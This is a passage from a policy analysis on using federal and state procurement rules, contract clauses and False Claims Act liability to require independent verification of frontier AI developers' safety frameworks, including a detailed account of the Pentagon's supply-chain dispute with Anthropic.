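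An agency can quickly add an eligibility requirement to a single purchase, but it needs a reason connected with that purchase. *Georgia v. President of the United States* (Grant, 2022), a federal appeals court opinion on vaccine rules for contractors, sets out the basic limits. An agency must state its needs in the solicitation and award the contract based only on the factors published there. It may include restrictive conditions only as far as its needs require or the law authorizes. A bidder can challenge a condition that goes further as "unduly restrictive of competition".

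A scored factor looks safer because it excludes nobody, but it would not make a rule lawful if the government had no authority to issue it. In the vaccine case, the court also barred the government from considering bidders' compliance with the mandate when one of the challengers was competing for the contract, according to *Court Partially Lifts Nationwide Injunction of EO 14042 Contractor Vaccination Requirements*, a law firm alert.

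Since 1996, federal law has restricted the addition of new contractor certifications, or signed statements, to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Congress must specifically require the certification, or the council that writes the regulation must justify it in writing and get approval from the head of federal procurement policy. Congress wanted to cut paperwork, but the restriction means that a new certification can take longer to introduce than a contract clause that demands more of the contractor.

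An approved-supplier list also needs a written justification, and suppliers must get a prompt chance to show they qualify. Such a list would suit verification well, since dozens of agencies might buy the same model. It could name the models that have a current certificate, much as FedRAMP lists authorized cloud services.

The best combination is an eligibility requirement backed by a contract clause. The requirement makes the developer get verified before the sale, and the clause covers what happens afterward. An agency could use a scored factor for the first year, while verifiers are scarce, and announce from the start when verification will become a requirement.

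### Statute, regulation or presidential order

A statute is the strongest basis for such a rule. Congress can decide whom the government buys from and on what terms, and a condition it has authorized would satisfy the limit on restrictive terms. But legislation is slow, and CMMC took almost six years to get from a defence law to its first contracts.

Changing the FAR normally involves publishing a proposal, taking comments and writing a final rule. This can take years too, but suppliers can point out mistakes, and a later administration has to repeat much of the process to undo the rule.

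A presidential order can reach contracts within a month. President Trump signed Executive Order 14398, on contractors' diversity programs, on 26 March 2026. *FAR Council Moves Quickly on DEI Executive Order* (Anderson, Arnholt and Barnes, 2026) reports that the FAR Council gave agencies a model clause on 17 April, well ahead of its 60-day deadline. Agencies had to start using the clause a week later and try to add it to existing contracts by 24 July. The council made these changes through class deviations. If an existing contractor refuses the clause, officials must consider ending its contract for the government's convenience, according to *FAR Council Issues Deviation Implementing EO 14398* (Mondaq, 2026).

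That speed created a legal risk. The National Law Review reports that nineteen states and the District of Columbia have sued over how agencies carried out the order, arguing in part that the government skipped the notice and comment that procurement law requires. An administration that wanted verification quickly could start with a deviation, but it should open a formal rulemaking at the same time.

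An agency acting alone would also find it harder to require verification because federal law steers agencies towards ordinary commercial terms when they buy commercial products, which most AI assistants are. Clauses that carry out a statute or an executive order are exempt, so either would give a verification clause a stronger legal basis.

### How far the Procurement Act reaches

Presidents usually base orders like these on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, often called the Procurement Act. Its stated purpose is to give the government "an economical and efficient system" for buying things, and it lets the president set policies he considers necessary to carry out the act. *Navigating a New Judicial Landscape* (2024), a law firm newsletter, recounts how presidents of both parties have used the act to pursue policies on affirmative action, the environment and minimum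 wages. An older Congressional Research Service report, *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors*, describes the power as covering any policy the president considers necessary to promote economy or efficiency.

The Covid-19 vaccine mandate showed the limits of that reading. In September 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to put a workplace safety clause in most service and construction contracts. The clause required contractors to ensure that employees who worked on a federal contract, or shared a workplace with someone who did, were vaccinated. The government argued that this would make contractors more efficient. Three federal appeals courts upheld orders blocking the mandate.

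Judge Grant, writing for the Eleventh Circuit, concluded that the act's statement of purpose gives the president no power. In her view, he can only tell agencies how to use powers that the act's detailed provisions already give them. Those provisions let an agency set standards for what it buys, and she found nothing in them about the health of a contractor's whole workforce. When Congress wants contractors to serve some other social policy, she noted, it usually passes a law that says so. She accepted that vaccination might well reduce lost workdays, and wrote that the mandate "would stand up nicely" if the act required only a perceived link to efficiency.

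She also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to use a power of vast economic and political significance. The Sixth Circuit reached a similar result in *Kentucky v. Biden* (Larsen, 2023). According to Morrison Foerster's *Sixth Circuit Follows Suit in Affirming Preliminary Injunction* (2023), the court held that the act does not authorize a rule that "simply makes contractors more efficient".

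These were rulings on preliminary injunctions, so the judges decided only that the challengers would probably win. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in 2023 but withdrew its ruling after Biden ended the policy. The D.C. Circuit requires only a close enough connection, or nexus, between an order and economy or efficiency. According to Grant, this test is lenient enough to allow an order that might raise the government's costs.

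Courts have also split over Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors' employees. The Ninth Circuit ruled against it (Nagel, Taylor and colleagues, 2024, *Ninth Circuit Says Federal Contractor Minimum Wage Is Unlawful*), while the Tenth Circuit ruled for it. The Fifth Circuit, which had ruled against the vaccine mandate, sided with the Tenth on wages in February 2025. It left the trial court to consider the major questions doctrine (Law360, 2025, *5th Circuit*). A verification order could therefore survive in one part of the country and fail in another, and most frontier developers are headquartered in the Ninth Circuit.

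An order requiring verification would be easiest to defend if it worked like a product standard. An agency that puts a model on a classified network clearly needs to know that nobody has tampered with it and that its safeguards work. Grant notes that Congress has also let agencies refuse to deal with firms that fail certain cybersecurity qualifications. That authority might support the part of a check that covers model weights.

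Checking the developer's whole framework, including models that it uses only internally, is harder to justify. The government could argue that the company's internal controls affect every model it delivers, much as conditions in a factory affect every part made there. This argument is reasonable for a military system but weak for an assistant that drafts letters. An order that barred agencies from buying anything from an unverified developer would look a lot like the vaccine mandate.

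The major questions doctrine is probably less of a threat. The vaccine mandate affected millions of workers, whereas a verification rule would cover a handful of companies, at perhaps $1.25 million a year each. But a judge might still see control over frontier AI as politically significant, especially if the president had presented the order as a way to regulate the technology.

The proposal's supporters want government purchasing to make AI safer for everyone, but that purpose is the hardest to defend in a presidential order. An order would be easier to defend if it told each agency to record why it needed verification for a particular kind of purchase. Supporters who want the broader requirement should ask Congress for it.

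A rule should also be careful about what it requires developers to publish. Grant cites *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), in which the Supreme Court found that Congress had not been concerned with public disclosure of trade secrets when it passed the Procurement Act and several other laws. A developer could cite that case to challenge an order to publish a verifier's full report. It would have less reason to object to publishing a short summary whose contents it had agreed on with the verifier in advance.

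Courts may also read a clause more narrowly than its drafters intended. In October a federal judge in Maryland refused to block Executive Order 14398, but held that its clause covers only work performed under the contract that contains it. He wrote that enforcement over speech or conduct outside the contract "may well be unconstitutional retaliation", as quoted in National Law Review's *Court Refuses to Block Executive Order Barring ‘Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities’*. A developer in a public dispute with the administration, as Anthropic was in the spring, might also claim retaliation if an agency suspended its model over a change in its published policy. The agency could defend the suspension more easily if it followed automatically from a lapsed certificate.

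### Executive Order 14438

President Trump's latest order based on the Procurement Act concerns congressional requests to contractors, not AI safety. Executive Order 14438, signed on 20 November 2026, requires contractors to notify the White House and their contracting agency immediately when Congress asks about their "communications or work with the executive branch", and to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged. The order cites the president's constitutional authority as well as the act, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026).

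The link to efficiency is that uncoordinated disclosures could lead to duplicate lawsuits and make agencies reluctant to share information with contractors. This link seems no closer than the one between vaccination and lost workdays. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026) suggests that courts may have to resolve the issues the order raises. No ruling on the order is known as of early December. For now, the order is better evidence of how broadly a president is willing to use the act than of what the act allows.

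It also shows how an order can take effect without changing much in contracts. Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026) explains that the order is not self-executing and does not amend the FAR. OMB has to write guidance, with no deadline, and contractors can expect new clauses or contract changes. Executive Order 14398, by contrast, included the text of its clause and a 30-day deadline, and a verification order should do the same.

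Order 14438 might require a developer to tell the White House before answering a congressional committee's request for a verifier's report prepared under a federal contract. The order does not cover inquiries into a company's unrelated commercial business, so it would be less likely to apply to a report that the developer had commissioned for all its customers. Moore & Van Allen adds that contractors' employees keep their statutory protection when they report violations of law to Congress.

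### When a state is buying and when it is regulating

The Procurement Act doesn't bind California, but federal law can still override state rules. When a state sets terms for its own purchases as a private buyer might, courts generally assume that Congress did not mean to interfere. But if the state uses its spending to control how companies behave outside those purchases, courts may treat the condition as regulation.

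Two Supreme Court cases on labour law show the difference between a state using its purchases to regulate and a state acting as an ordinary buyer. Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labour law three times in five years. The court struck down the policy in 1986 because the state was punishing conduct that federal law already dealt with. In 1993 the court let a Massachusetts agency require every contractor on the cleanup of Boston Harbor to accept a labour agreement for the project, because a private owner might have wanted the same terms to get the job done on time.

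A 2007 Ninth Circuit ruling is more directly useful to California. It concerned rules that required public bodies around Los Angeles to choose cleaner vehicles. The court held that the state could direct its own purchases this way because efficient buying can serve a state's other purposes as well as save it money.

On that reasoning, California could probably require a certificate for each model it buys and agree on terms for keeping the certificate current. Its legal position would be weaker if it cut off all business with a developer as a penalty for breaking SB 53, since that would resemble Wisconsin's rule. Newsom's idea of denying state contracts to companies that a court has found undermined privacy or civil liberties raises the same difficulty.

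A court will find a state rule preempted only if it conflicts with a federal law or enters a field that Congress has reserved for itself. Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. If it passes one that restricts the states, the survival of state purchasing rules will depend on its wording. President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws gives some reason for optimism, because it told his advisers not to propose overriding state rules on government procurement and use of AI.

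States have less freedom when their purchasing rules affect foreign policy. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies doing business with Burma, because it interfered with federal sanctions. If a state added its own exclusions for foreign AI models, courts could strike them down for the same reason.

### Terms the rule needs

The figures below are illustrative and apply to federal or state buyers.

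| Term | Possible rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Those of developers above the size thresholds in the Illinois law | Companies already have to work out whether they qualify |
| Purchases | Any order in which a covered model is a material feature, whatever the price | A price threshold would miss cheap subscriptions |
| Assurance level | AAL-2, plus an opinion on adequacy for higher-risk uses | AAL-1 can miss gaps between paperwork and practice |
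| Age of certificate | No more than six months, at award and throughout the contract | Models and frameworks change quickly |
| Developer outside the contract | A signed undertaking from the developer to the agency | The contractor can't see inside the developer |
| Framework changes | Marked text 15 business days ahead, or the same day if the change only makes the rules stricter | The verifier needs time to compare versions |
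| Suspension | No new users once a certificate lapses, and no use at all after the repair period or a serious incident | Gives the agency a step short of losing the tool |
| Repair period | 45 days, but none after a knowingly false statement or a refusal of access | Honest lapses deserve a chance to fix them |
| Waivers | 90 days, renewable once, signed by a senior official outside the buying office, with published reasons | Easy waivers would become routine |
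| Other jurisdictions' audits | Accepted if they cover the same model and framework at the same depth | Avoids paying for the same check twice |

The price of a purchase is a poor measure of its importance. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1, so a rule that covered only contracts worth $250,000 or more would have exempted both offers.

When a developer sells through a reseller, the usual approach is to hold the reseller, as main contractor, responsible for the developer's compliance. Order 14398's clause requires contractors to report any "known or reasonably knowable" violation by a subcontractor. A reseller can't reasonably know whether OpenAI skipped a test, though the rule could work for an office-cleaning firm. The government also normally has no contract with a subcontractor, so it can't enforce a term that the main contractor passed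 down. A signed undertaking from the developer would be a direct promise to the government. The developer could write one and give it to all its resellers, so small firms wouldn't have to bargain with a much larger company.

The undertaking should also give the verifier access to the developer's records. The clause in Order 14398 is a useful precedent because it requires contractors to give agencies access to books, records and accounts.

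An agency should accept a foreign audit for the parts of a check that the audit covers. Results from independent evaluators under the EU Code could count towards the testing part, but a company's self-assessment under the Code would not count.

The core of such a clause could be quite short.

> *This sample clause is an illustration, not tested legal text.*
>
> 1. For each Covered Model, the Offeror shall submit a Certificate that a Listed Verifier issued at AAL-2 or higher within the six months before award.
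> 2. The Contractor shall maintain a current Certificate for as long as the Agency uses the Covered Model.
> 3. For each Covered Model, the Developer shall follow the Framework version named in the Certificate, or a later version that the Verifier finds at least as protective.
> 4. The Developer shall send the Agency and the Verifier the marked text of any change to the Framework at least 15 business days before it takes effect. If a change only makes the Framework stricter, same-day notice is enough.
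> 5. If a Certificate lapses, the Agency may immediately stop adding users. If the Verifier has not restored it within 45 days, the Agency may suspend use of the Covered Model and terminate the order for cause.
> 6. The Contractor shall deliver an undertaking in which the Developer agrees directly with the Agency to be bound by paragraphs 3 and 4.

Under paragraph 3, a developer must keep its original promise for what it supplies under the contract, even if it later rewrites its framework. It can still change its policy for other customers.

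### Liability for false statements

The False Claims Act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to submit one. A developer that lied to a reseller could therefore be liable even though the reseller sent the invoices. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The penalty is three times the government's loss, plus roughly $14,000 to $28,600 for each false claim at 2025 rates. An employee who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered, which might reveal lapses that a verifier would miss. California has a similar law for state contracts.

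The government has to show that the statement was false. This is much easier for a fact, such as "We tested version 4.2 on 3 May", than for an opinion, such as "We believe our safeguards are strong", which would be nearly impossible to disprove. A signed statement about a safety framework should therefore consist of dates, versions, tests and approvals.

The false statement must also be material, meaning it would tend to influence the government's decision to pay. Agencies sometimes try to settle this in advance by having the contractor agree that a clause is material, as in Order 14398. Courts may give that agreement only limited weight. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit blocked similar wording in federal grant conditions and said courts must judge materiality on the facts of each case. In another lawsuit, the government conceded that it would still have to prove materiality, according to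 National Law Review's *Plaintiffs Voluntarily Dismiss Challenge to EO 14398*.

An agency's own behaviour is part of the evidence of whether a promise was material. If the agency learns that a developer has broken the promise and keeps paying without objection, the developer can argue that the promise never mattered. A clause that the agency has used to suspend models would be much better proof that it did matter than a clause that merely contains the word "material".

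The government's loss may be hard to calculate if the assistant worked well. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit overturned a damages award against the contractor SAIC, which the government had accused of falsely certifying that it had no conflicts of interest, because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury to ignore the value of the work the agency received. A developer would likewise argue that the jury should consider the value of its assistant. For a $1 subscription there would be almost no damages to triple, so the penalty per claim and the loss of future business would matter more.

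Companies take these cases seriously. In April 2026 IBM agreed to pay $17 million to settle allegations over its efforts to increase workforce diversity, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Executive Order 14398 Targets Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities in Federal Contracts*. IBM denied the alleged conduct, and the settlement doesn't show how a court would have ruled.

### One contract from solicitation to enforcement

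Suppose a federal agency expects to pay $200,000 a month for an AI assistant that summarizes disability claims for 3,000 staff. Before issuing the solicitation, an official records that the agency needs a verified developer because the assistant will read medical records and run software on the agency's network, so a stolen or tampered model could do serious damage. The solicitation includes the illustrative clause and states that the agency will reject any offer without a current certificate.

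Three companies bid. One is disqualified because its model has no certificate. Another has a seven-month-old certificate and can't renew it before award. The third is an integrator, a company that builds the assistant around another developer's model. It submits the developer's undertaking and a five-month-old certificate that names the model and version 5.0 of the developer's framework. The integrator wins the contract, and the verifier renews the certificate a month later.

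In version 5.0, the developer promises to have an outside team attack the model's filters before every release and to fix any serious weakness before releasing the model. Six months into the contract, the developer adopts version 5.1, which provides for outside attacks only "where appropriate". The developer calls the change a clarification and has sent the marked text 15 business days ahead, as the undertaking requires. The verifier has concluded that the new version is weaker, so the certificate lapses when version 5.1 takes effect.

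The agency has no urgent reason to switch off the model on its network, because the model hasn't changed and an outside team attacked its filters under the old rules. The agency stops adding users, refuses any upgrade to a newer model, and tells the integrator in writing that the 45-day repair period has begun. It also writes that continuing to pay does not mean it accepts the change, which protects a later claim under the False Claims Act.

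The developer hasn't broken its undertaking yet, but it would if it supplied a new model under the contract without the outside attacks. It can repair the lapse by confirming in writing that it will keep the old practice for every model it supplies to the agency. This should take little extra work if it sells everyone the same model. It can also try to persuade the verifier that a new method protects users equally well.

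If the developer refuses, the agency can suspend the model on day 46. The solicitation should have asked the integrator to name a second certified model it could switch to within 60 days. The integrator's contract with the developer should let it recover the cost, or it will pay for a decision it didn't make. If staff can't process claims without the assistant, a senior official outside the buying office could grant a 90-day waiver and publish the reason.

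Suppose the developer signs the confirmation and the verifier restores the certificate. Two months later, the developer supplies a new model that has not undergone an outside attack, but tells the integrator that it has. The integrator passes this on and sends three monthly invoices, and the agency pays $600,000 before an employee reports the truth.

The developer could be liable for causing false claims. If a court decided the agency had received nothing of value, the loss would be the full $600,000 and triple damages would be $1.8 million. If the court decided an unverified assistant was worth 90% of the price, the loss would be $60,000 and triple damages would be $180,000. Penalties for the three invoices would add roughly $43,000 to $86,000. The integrator would probably owe nothing under the act if it had honestly relied on the developer's statement, but might be liable if it had seen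 warning signs and chosen not to ask about them.

The agency could suspend the model immediately, because the repair period doesn't apply to a knowingly false statement. It could also start proceedings to bar the developer from federal contracts for a time. The ban would probably cost a large developer more than the lawsuit, even with triple damages.

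## Would purchasing power change developers' behaviour, and what could go wrong?

A developer banned from federal contracts loses only what those contracts are worth to it. Direct sales to government are now a tiny part of the largest developers' business, but losing them can do damage beyond the lost revenue.

### The money

In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, so the table shows both the full amount and half of it.

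| Revenue | Amount | $200 million as a share | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| Anthropic, 12 months to September 2026 | About $35 billion | 0.57% | 0.29% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 times four | $67.8 billion | 0.29% | 0.15% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 times four | About $40 billion | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| OpenAI, annualized at the end of November 2026 | About $50 billion | 0.4% | 0.2% |

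The award could have been worth 4.4% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 ($200 million of $4.59 billion). A year later, the same amount was worth about 0.5% because the company had grown. The share would be even smaller for Google, which earns most of its money from advertising.

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because they come from its filings for going public. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* gives the 2025 total, Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* the third quarter, and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* the 12-month figure. OpenAI is still private, and its $10 billion for the third quarter comes from one unnamed person, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, which adds that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. The $50 billion is from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at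 About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that an earlier figure was about $70 billion and that the revision partly reflected different accounting. Multiplying a quarter by four also assumes that sales stay level, and Anthropic's haven't. But the conclusion would hold even if OpenAI's true revenue were only $20 billion a year, because the whole award would still be just 1% of it.

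Actual government spending is probably lower than the ceilings suggest. Government agency contracts account for less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to the company's prospectus, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. That figure may leave out some sales through resellers, and it comes from a year when the president told agencies to stop using the company's models.

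Whether 1% is enough depends on what the government asks for. Verification at about $1.25 million a year is cheap next to even $100 million in sales, but holding back a model is expensive. Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter. If a new model would add a tenth to its sales, a two-week delay would cost it about $258 million, more than the Pentagon's ceiling. A purchasing rule could therefore get a developer to pay for a check, but the contract money alone is unlikely to make it delay a release.

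### What the revenue share leaves out

OpenAI and Anthropic have offered agencies their chatbots for $1, so developers evidently want government customers for reasons other than money. One reason is probably access to classified work. A company that runs its models on military networks learns what those users need and gets a head start on later contracts. It can also tell a bank or a hospital that the Pentagon trusts its product.

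Government requirements also reach developers through other companies' products. The design software company Figma had built AI features on Claude, Anthropic's model, for products it sells to federal agencies. In May 2026 it warned investors that the government's dispute with Anthropic could harm its federal sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). If agencies stopped accepting products built on an unverified model, Figma would have good reason to choose a verified one. It might well use the same model for its private customers, and a count of government contracts would not include those private sales.

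Anthropic warns in its prospectus that government action could harm it indirectly by damaging its reputation with customers, partners, employees and investors, whatever the outcome. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of how large the effect would be. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better test.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

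The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, was already using Claude in sensitive military systems when its dispute with Anthropic began. The department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to two of them, domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the company rejected Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's request to drop those limits, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its models. Hegseth then publicly declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. He issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

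Refusing to buy Claude would have affected only the department's own contracts with Anthropic. The designation also let the department keep Anthropic's products out of its contractors' work, and the department began asking contractors to certify that they weren't using them.

Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, defended this on CNBC in November. He argued that many companies in the department's supply chain develop weapons, so a model whose terms rule out weapons development is a risk to that supply chain. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms also excluded battlefield management, which goes well beyond the two uses in most accounts of the dispute. The department also worried that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department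 Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it had some evidence for this, because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would violate its terms.

Anthropic replied that it had no hostile intent and that a law about sabotage shouldn't apply to a supplier that openly disagrees about contract terms. It said Hegseth hadn't given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. It also accused the department of punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety.

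Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got two results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the first designation as "unlawful retaliation" and issued a permanent injunction (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The law behind that designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system.

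On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. The majority held that the person need not intend harm. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. But the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Henderson dissented, reading FASCSA as requiring malicious intent too, according to Steptoe.

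The different wording of the two laws can explain why one designation fell and the other survived, but not why the courts disagreed about the department's motive. Both courts had the same facts and record, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Lin found that the department was retaliating for what Anthropic had said. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the department acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term, and treated the department's failure to follow the required procedure as harmless error.

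Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and 17 former national security officials supported the request a week later. The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full-court rehearings are rare, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflicting California ruling improve Anthropic's chances. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request. No decision had emerged as of early December, so the FASCSA designation remains in force.

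### What the pressure achieved

Anthropic has kept its two limits, at least in public. It says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it made this estimate while it was suing. Its revenue grew by more than 140% in the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the designation. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It could afford to keep its limits, though it might have grown faster without the dispute.

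The Pentagon also had trouble giving up Anthropic's models. It used them to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, and in May Michael called the company's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because it can find and fix software vulnerabilities. By mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026) and would no longer depend on a single provider.

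The more worrying lesson for supporters of verification is that a government can use its purchasing power to remove safeguards as well as to require them. The limits in dispute concern how customers use Claude, so a check of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would probably not have covered them. But the D.C. Circuit's reasoning might also extend to the safeguards in such a policy. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* describes the court's test as whether a supplier could deny, disrupt or limit functions that the government considers operationally necessary. If a military laboratory needed answers about pathogens for vaccine research, the department could argue that a filter blocking those questions limited such a function and was a supply chain risk, even if the developer's framework required the filter and a verifier had confirmed that it worked.

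GSA's abandoned ban on refusals would have created a similar conflict through an ordinary contract clause. A developer could have faced one agency that wanted proof of its safeguards and another that wanted them removed. The former officials argue in their brief that companies can't keep their safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation.

The department shouldn't have to depend on a tool that may stop working in the middle of a battle, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how a country fights. Both points justify buying from someone else, but they are weaker reasons for making third parties stop using the product, especially while the department was still using it.

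A verification rule could reduce the conflict by including a way to adjust safeguards for particular users. The vaccine laboratory could ask for a version with looser biology filters, and the verifier could confirm that only approved researchers could use it. This wouldn't help with a refusal on principle, such as Anthropic's on autonomous weapons. A contract clause also couldn't take away the powers that FASCSA gives the defense secretary. Congress would have to do that, perhaps by barring agencies from designating a company merely because it keeps a safeguard in its verified framework, while leaving them free to buy elsewhere.

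### Should buyers be regulating at all?

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, argues in a 2024 paper, *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, that governments shouldn't rely on purchasing to regulate AI. The paper is about Britain's decision to rely largely on guidance instead of legislation. He is mainly concerned with how public bodies use AI, but most of his reasoning also applies to verification.

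His first objection is that regulation by contract expects public buyers to turn broad principles into precise requirements, and most of them lack the knowledge to do so. They fall back on industry standards or on what the supplier tells them, so the companies end up writing much of their own regulation. The second is a conflict of interest, since the office that buys an AI system wants to use it and is therefore a poor judge of whether it is safe enough. Contracts also bind only the people who sign them, so someone harmed by a public body's badly chosen system usually can't enforce the contract.

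Sanchez-Graells proposes an independent authority that would set binding requirements for AI in the public sector and decide whether a public body may go ahead with a system. The authority could develop expertise that a single purchasing office never will, and it would not need the system it was judging to meet a deadline of its own.

The best reply is that a verifier chosen by a public body would judge the developer, so the buyer wouldn't have to do what Sanchez-Graells says it can't. The purchasing officer in the California department would check that a certificate exists, names the right model and hasn't expired. A contract can also take effect sooner than an authority that needs legislation, and it can cover a developer's testing and security, which an authority that supervised only public bodies' use of AI might not.

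That answers the point about skill better than the point about conflicts of interest. Someone in government still has to set the pass mark and grant exceptions, and the conflict returns if the buying agency does it. The Anthropic dispute supports Sanchez-Graells here, because the buyer demanded fewer restrictions. So a body outside the buying agency should set the pass mark, keep the list of verifiers and approve waivers, ideally one whose members Congress or a state legislature has protected from dismissal at will. The contract would then only enforce that body's decisions. Legal independence wouldn't guarantee that those decisions stand, but a defense secretary would at least have to overrule them openly.

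### When the agency needs the model anyway

Agencies will be tempted to waive the rule for the model they most want. The Pentagon used Claude in a war even after a dispute with its developer, so an expired certificate would be unlikely to have stopped it. If developers expect waivers, the developer with the best model has the least reason to cooperate with verification.

However, a rule can make cooperation worthwhile even if agencies often waive it. thezvi cites an adjusted operating margin of 11% for Anthropic in the third quarter, which leaves out some costs. At that margin, $100 million in yearly sales leaves about $11 million, so a $1.25 million check pays for itself if the developer sees more than roughly an 11% chance of losing those sales without one. If an agency waived the rule four times out of five, the chance would still be 20%. But the developer also has to let outsiders read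 its files, and it might prefer to gamble on a waiver if it expects them to find something embarrassing.

A waiver should therefore only delay a check, never replace it. The government could require the developer to sign a contract with the assigned verifier before the waiver began. The two 90-day waivers suggested earlier would allow about six months, enough for a full check. If the developer failed or refused the check, the agency would need another supplier. The Pentagon's experience suggests that switching takes longer than six months. It needed more than three months to move two-thirds of its work off Anthropic's models and gave itself until 30 September to finish, almost seven months after the formal determination. That is a good reason for agencies to have a second certified model available from the start.

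Publishing the reasons for each waiver would embarrass officials who used waivers too freely, but some military purchases are secret. For those, the department could report each waiver to the congressional defence committees and publish only the yearly total.

### Small suppliers

Placing the duty on the company that trained the model spares small suppliers the kind of costs that CMMC imposed on small defence contractors. But suppliers can still lose money when a developer loses its certificate, even though they have no control over whether that happens. Suppose a ten-person company sells state agencies $600,000 a year of case-management software that runs on a model whose certificate lapses. If moving to another model takes two engineers two months, at $15,000 a month each, the move costs $60,000, a tenth of the company's yearly sales to the state.

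Anthropic's designation has already created work of this kind. Contractors may have to find out where they use its products, directly or indirectly, report the use and stop if told to. Legal advice differs slightly on when they must act. National Law Review advises defence contractors to treat the order as an active requirement, while Mondaq says they have no duty to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. A large contractor can pay someone to work this out, but a ten-person company may stop bidding.

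A public list of certified models would remove most of the uncertainty. The rule could also give small suppliers 180 days instead of 45 to switch after an ordinary lapse, and make the developer pay reasonable switching costs if it caused the lapse. Agencies would carry some extra risk during the longer period, so the extension shouldn't apply after a theft of model weights or a serious incident.

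The Illinois thresholds would exempt a start-up that had trained a very capable model but earned less than $500 million. The exemption would protect competition, but would also let an agency buy a dangerous model from a company with little money for security. The rule could instead base coverage on the model's capability and require only AAL-1 at first. Even AAL-1 might cost more than a start-up could afford, so the government might have to subsidize it.

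### A certificate in place of judgement

Officials may stop asking questions once a developer has a certificate. The danger is greatest where the certificate sounds broader than it is, because officials could easily take "verified" to mean "safe for anything". A developer can follow an excellent safety framework and still sell an assistant that makes up facts about benefit claims.

Checks on developers also cannot settle disagreements over how the government uses a model, such as the Anthropic dispute over what the military should do with Claude. A fully certified model would still be available for mass surveillance if the contract allowed it.

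Purchasing offices should therefore still write their own assessment of the intended use, and do so before they see the certificate. The official could also be required to name one important risk that the certificate doesn't cover and explain how the agency will handle it. For the letter-drafting assistant, the risk might be that a letter gives the wrong deadline for an appeal, and the agency might handle it by having a caseworker read every letter. Some officials will paste in the same paragraph each time, but an auditor can spot that by comparing files, which is easier than discovering that nobody thought about the question.

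### Models outside the rule's reach

A developer can escape a purchasing rule by not selling to government. If Anthropic's government contracts really bring in less than 1% of its revenue, it could give them up with little financial harm. The Pentagon has also already excluded the company, so a new Pentagon rule on verification would give it little reason to comply. A purchasing rule would also have little influence on foreign developers or on companies that give their models away.

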